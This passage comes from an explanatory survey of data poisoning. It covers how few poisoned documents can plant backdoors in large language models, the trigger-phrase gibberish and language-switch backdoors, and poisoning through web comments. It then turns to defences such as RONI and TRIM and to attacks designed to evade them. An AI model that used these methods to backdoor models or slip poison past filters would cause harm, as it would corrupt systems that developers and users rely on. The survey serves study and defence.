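Measuring poison as a percentage of the training data can be misleading for large language models, which learn from huge collections of text. Even 0.1% of such a collection is more text than most attackers could plant, and earlier studies that assumed a fixed percentage implied that larger models would be harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They worked mainly at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

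They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In half of the runs, the amount of text grew with the model, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The other runs gave the two smallest models half or twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text to teach the models a backdoor, so that they would produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and otherwise behave normally. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

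The number of poisoned examples also mattered most for a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. It mattered most in fine-tuning too (the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples), where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

SpamBayes's token score offers an analogy for why clean data may not dilute the poison in a language model's training data. Suppose the mailbox in the earlier example grows tenfold, to 50,000 spam and 50,000 ham emails. If the colleague's surname still appears in only 20 ham emails, 101 attack emails raise its score to about 0.83. If the surname appears in 200 ham emails, the same attack raises its score only to about 0.34. Clean mail protects a word only if it contains that word, and a backdoor's trigger is usually something that clean text almost never contains. Language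 models don't learn by counting words in this way, so the analogy is only suggestive.

None of this contradicts Kearns and Li, because their theorem is about errors on ordinary inputs, and a well-hidden backdoor barely changes those errors. The poisoned share of the training data is still a natural measure for attacks that do general damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) uses this share to study how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text when part of its training text is corrupted.

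Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple backdoors and noted that more complex behavior might require more data. Two papers from 2026 support this caution. *SilentCall* reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but the threshold was higher. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 examples, and success became common only at about 1,000. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, by Hu, Hu and colleagues, describes a test in which a more complex behavior appeared on 20% of prompts when poison made up 0.1% of the training text, but on only 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one kind of backdoor and is not a general threshold.

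Adding clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. A copy fine-tuned on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

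They suggest that the ordinary lists provide a contrast. Without them, the name and the task always occur together, so nothing in the training data links the German habit specifically to the name. The effect still required a minimum number of poisoned examples, and it was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones. A defender who tests a suspicious batch of data on its own could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

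All these counts refer to documents that reach the training data. Nelson and colleagues could assume that a filter would train on every email the attacker sent, but developers of language models discard most of the web text they collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated what would happen to text planted in the comment sections of web pages. They estimated that about 0.13% of attempts would end up in a training set, so an attacker who needed 250 documents would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages. They consider this feasible with automated posting. When they planted a preference for one brand over another in their own experiments, later training on clean conversations removed most of the effect, and it removed more in larger models.

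## Choosing a defense and measuring its cost

The third step of the evaluation is to strengthen the system. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues proposed regularization, which penalizes complex rules, against causative attacks and information hiding against exploratory ones. They also proposed randomization against targeted attacks of both kinds. All three reappear in the 2010 paper in different roles, alongside RONI, the defense that discards harmful training examples.

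Barreno and colleagues (2010) warn that defenses that protect a learner against the worst case will usually make it less accurate on average. They had described one form of this trade-off in 2006. A learner that relies more on prior knowledge gives an attacker less influence over it, but legitimate data also influence it less, so it adapts more slowly.

### Limiting what attackers can learn

In 2006, information hiding mostly meant keeping the classifier's decision boundary secret, so that attackers couldn't work out which inputs it would accept. The authors doubted that hiding the training data would help much, because attackers usually know something about the problem already. By 2010 the idea had become two practical measures, limiting what attackers learn about the training data and limiting the feedback they get. (The 2010 paper uses the phrase "information hiding" only for an attacker's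 camouflage.)

Training data are hard to keep secret because they have to resemble real inputs, which attackers can often see. Feedback is easier to restrict. A mail system can stop sending bounce messages and loading remote images, since spammers can use both to learn what happened to a message. A defender can't cut off all feedback, but restricting some of it makes the attacker work harder. The defender could also send false feedback. "Can Machine Learning Be Secure?" (2006) describes tricking attackers into believing that a certain intrusion would get through, then watching for anyone who tries it.

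The purpose of randomization also changed between 2006 and 2010. In 2006, the idea was to vary the boundary's position slightly, so that an attacker targeting one input couldn't be sure of having moved the boundary far enough. In 2010, randomization is a defense against probing, and the classifier gives some inputs a random label with a certain probability. An attacker can presumably repeat a query and average the answers, so the defense only raises the number of queries needed. It also adds errors on ordinary inputs, and Barreno and colleagues expected it to suit few situations.

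Secrecy can also help against poisoning, though the 2006 table did not suggest this. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) tested a targeted poisoning attack on an Android malware detector. The attack worked half the time when the attacker knew all the features (the properties of an app that the detector measures), 12% of the time when the attacker knew 60% of them, and 3% when the attacker knew 20%. On an image classifier, however, hiding the outer part of each image from the attacker made little difference.

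### Features that are hard to fake

A defender can also choose features that an attacker can't easily change. Sculley and colleagues built a spam filter that matches words inexactly, so adding, deleting or swapping a few letters doesn't disguise a word. Globerson and Roweis trained a classifier to keep working when an attacker removes some of its most informative features.

The features should also be related to the attack. Mahoney and Chan found accidental differences between normal and hostile traffic in a dataset for testing intrusion detectors. A detector could do well on the test by learning these differences without learning much about intrusions. In a red herring attack, the attacker exploits the same weakness deliberately.

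Anagram, an intrusion detector by Wang and colleagues, combines feature choice with randomization. It examines byte sequences, typically three to seven bytes long, which are harder to imitate than the frequencies of single bytes. It also tests randomly chosen parts of each packet separately, so an attacker has to make every part look normal.

Dalvi and colleagues instead changed how the classifier interprets its inputs. Their classifier accounts for the chance that an innocent-looking message is spam, disguised with the least effort needed to evade detection. The calculation assumes that the attacker chose the best disguise against the original classifier and has not yet reacted to the new one. In the 2010 paper's game, by contrast, the attacker moves after the defender and can respond to the new classifier. Even without an attack, the adjusted classifier gets some inputs wrong that the original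 got right.

### Robust statistics

For causative attacks, Barreno and colleagues turned to robust statistics, which studies how to limit the effect of a small share of bad data. Suppose five sensors report temperatures of 20, 21, 21, 22 and 23 degrees. The mean is 21.4 and the median is 21. If an attacker changes the last reading to 1,000, the mean rises to 216.8, but the median stays at 21.

Two measures describe this difference. The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that lets an attacker push the result as far as they like. A single bad reading can do this to the mean, even among many sensors, so the mean's breakdown point is effectively zero, while the median's is one half. The influence function describes how the effect of a small amount of bad data depends on that data's value. It grows without limit for the mean but is bounded for the median. A defender would want a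 learning method with a high breakdown point and a bounded influence function.

Regularization became part of this approach. Christmann and Steinwart had shown that some common loss functions, combined with suitable regularization, give a learner a bounded influence function. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues had hoped simply that regularization would remove complexity that an attacker might exploit.

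Later evidence on regularization is mixed. In the intrusion detection test by Biggio and colleagues, the looser fit withstood far more poisoned data. Suciu and colleagues suggest that regularization can weaken the effect of individual poisoned examples, though an attacker may make up for this by adding more. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) report in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that stronger regularization can even make a classifier more vulnerable, because it becomes less able to fit the poisoned points. Presumably a flexible classifier can fit a few odd points by changing only part of its boundary, while a rigid one may have to move the whole boundary.

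### Combining several classifiers

Another approach allows for an attacker who controls all the data. The defender runs several classifiers, called experts, and combines their predictions, giving more weight to those that have done well so far. The measure of success is regret:

regret = total cost of the combined predictions − total cost of the best single expert

If the best expert makes 40 errors on 1,000 emails and the combination makes 55, the regret is 15 errors, or 0.015 per email. Some versions of this game have methods whose average regret approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. The defender then does almost as well as the best expert without knowing in advance which expert will be best.

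An attacker now has to fool a set of experts, which can have different strengths. But the combination can have low regret and still make many errors, because an attack that fools every expert also fools the combination. If that happens, Barreno and colleagues suggest designing a new expert against the attack and adding it to the set.

### How RONI works

The 2006 paper also proposed detecting poisoning by running the trained classifier on a test set of known intrusions and their variants. An unusual number of errors would suggest an attack. RONI applies a similar test to each training example before the classifier learns from it, so it also identifies which examples to discard.

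In the 2010 experiments, the defender starts with an inbox of about 1,000 labeled messages, half of them spam, and decides whether to add each new message to the training data:

1. Set aside 25 ham and 25 spam messages from the inbox as a calibration set.
2. From the other 950, draw three pairs of sets, each with 100 training messages and 100 quiz messages.
3. Train SpamBayes on each training set with and without the new message, and compare how many ham and spam messages in the quiz set it labels correctly.
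4. Average the changes over the three pairs. Do the same for every calibration message, to find out how much an ordinary message changes the results.
5. Reject the new message if the change for either ham or spam is more than three standard deviations below the median for the calibration messages.

For example, if calibration messages have a median effect of zero on the number of correctly labeled ham messages, with a standard deviation of one, RONI rejects any message that reduces that number by more than three.

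The test is sensitive because its training sets are small. One dictionary attack email among 100 ordinary messages is about 1% of the data, the same share that crippled the full filter. Among 10,000 messages, the effect of a single email would be much harder to detect.

### What RONI stopped and what it cost

RONI rejected every dictionary attack email because each one changed the results by more than five standard deviations, well past the threshold. It rejected far fewer focused attack emails, only 7% when the attacker had guessed 10% of the target's words and 25% when the attacker had guessed all of them. The table shows how often the filter labeled ham correctly when attack emails made up 1% of the training data. For focused attacks, the figures cover only the targeted messages.

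| Attack | Correct without RONI | Correct with RONI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 95% |
| Dictionary, Aspell list | 66% | 95% |
| Dictionary, Usenet list | 47% | 95% |
| Dictionary, every token | 4.6% | 95% |
| Focused, 10% of words guessed | 78% | 79% |
| Focused, 50% of words guessed | 5.8% | 19% |
| Focused, all words guessed | 0% | 21% |

RONI catches dictionary attacks more reliably than focused attacks because it checks for damage on quiz sets, which are samples of mail. A dictionary attack disrupts the filtering of almost all legitimate mail, so the damage shows up in any sample, whereas a focused attack targets one future message that may have little in common with the quiz messages. When the attacker guesses more of the target message's words, the attack also affects more ordinary mail, which probably explains why RONI then catches more of the attack emails.

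RONI also has drawbacks when there is no attack. It wrongly rejected 2.8% of ham and 3.1% of spam, and the share of ham that the filter labeled correctly fell from 97% to 95%, mostly because more ham was labeled "unsure". Surprisingly, the share of spam labeled correctly rose from 80% to 87%. Barreno and colleagues suggest that some ordinary messages happen to resemble attack emails and harm the filter more than they help it.

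Training with RONI took about 100 times as long, because the program trained several classifiers for every message. The program had not been optimized, and the work can run in parallel. RONI may also slow down learning. When a new kind of spam appears, correctly labeled examples of it may look more like ham than like older spam, and RONI may reject them, which would undermine the main reason for retraining a filter. "The Security of Machine Learning" leaves open how often this would happen.

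Whether RONI is worth using therefore depends partly on how often attacks occur. In these experiments, it lowers ham accuracy by 2 percentage points when there is no attack and raises it by 48 during a Usenet attack. On ham accuracy alone, it is worth using if such attacks are under way more than about 4% of the time. This estimate ignores computing time and assumes that attackers don't switch to an attack RONI misses.

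RONI had even better results in its first test, in 2008, when it caught every dictionary attack email with no false rejections. Nelson and colleagues used training sets of 20 messages and quiz sets of 50. Each attack email caused the filter to lose at least 6.8 correctly labeled ham messages on average, while no ordinary message caused a loss of more than 4.4. But all 120 ordinary messages were spam, and the experimenters could see the gap between the two groups before setting a threshold. In the 2010 test, the threshold came from the calibration set alone, which is closer to what a defender would have to do.

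Nelson and colleagues also tried a second defense, which the 2010 paper leaves out. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and ham, so they trained the filter on half the data and used the other half to choose new thresholds for the three labels. The filter then never labeled ham as spam, but it labeled almost all spam "unsure" even when attack emails were only 1% of the inbox.

### Later tests of RONI

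Spam filters are unusual in that one email can contain 90,000 words and do visible damage by itself, and RONI's success against dictionary attacks depends on this. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) tested RONI on regression, where a model predicts a number, such as a house price or a drug dose. Their attacks used many poisoned points that resembled ordinary data and had little effect individually. In one case, a model trained with RONI had an error about 18% higher than a model with no defense.

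Two standard methods from robust statistics also did poorly in these tests, because they were designed to handle outliers and the poisoned points were not outliers. Jagielski and colleagues had more success with their own method, TRIM, which repeatedly fits the model while leaving out the points that fit worst. Its error stayed within 1% of the error of a model trained on clean data. It was also much faster than RONI, taking 0.02 seconds on the house price data instead of almost 16. They tested TRIM against the attacks that had worked best on undefended models, so the results don't show how it would do against an attack designed to defeat it.

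Suciu and colleagues designed their attack with such defenses in mind. Before using a poisoned example, their attacker measures how much it harms a classifier's overall performance and discards it if the harm is too obvious, which is essentially the test RONI applies. They tried the attack on four systems, using a version of RONI without a clean quiz set, which they considered more realistic. RONI was too slow to run on an image classifier and timed out on a system that predicted data breaches. On the other two, a malware detector and a system that predicted which software flaws attackers would exploit, RONI found none of the poisoned examples in the runs it completed.

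They also built a variant for targeted attacks, which measures each example's effect on one particular misclassified input. It corrected 15% of the successful attacks on the malware detector, 20% on the breach predictor and 40% on the exploit predictor, but the exploit predictor's performance fell to 67% of its original level. The defender must also know which input the attacker targeted, so the variant is more useful for investigating an attack than for preventing one.

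Suciu and colleagues note that the original RONI needs a sizable set of clean data. Attack emails among the 50 calibration messages would increase the standard deviation and so loosen the threshold. If ordinary messages had almost no effect and all attack emails had the same effect, seven attack emails among the 50 would be enough to let every later one through. A small amount of earlier poisoning would not disable RONI in this way, but if the inbox is already badly poisoned, the filter has no reliable baseline.

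RONI finds an example's effect by retraining without it, which is impractical for large models. Influence functions, the tool from robust statistics, can estimate the effect without retraining, so the idea behind RONI can be used on a larger scale. They can also help attackers, and Koh and colleagues used them to design poisoned data.

### Attacks designed to pass the filter

Koh and colleagues studied five defenses other than RONI. Before training, these defenses remove anomalies, such as points far from their neighbors or points that the model fits badly. Existing attacks failed against them, but with attacks designed to evade them, adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%.

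One of their methods placed poisoned points close together, so that each had near neighbors and looked normal. They also found that poisoned points don't have to fit the finished model badly, so a defender can't rely on discarding the points with the highest loss. Their attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure, which is more than most real attackers would know. Still, the 2010 tests of RONI left out such attacks, since neither the dictionary attack nor the focused attack tried to avoid the defense.

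Poisoning defenses still have trouble with poisoned data that look normal. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied malware detectors that learn from labels supplied by antivirus programs, which an attacker can sometimes cause to mislabel files. They tested six defenses, again not including RONI, and all gave only limited protection. Most of these defenses rely on poisoned examples standing out, but the ones in this study closely resembled ordinary files.

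Yang and colleagues therefore recommend collecting the data more carefully. Developers should record where each file came from, limit the number or weight of near-identical files, and check doubtful labels by other means, such as running the file in isolation.
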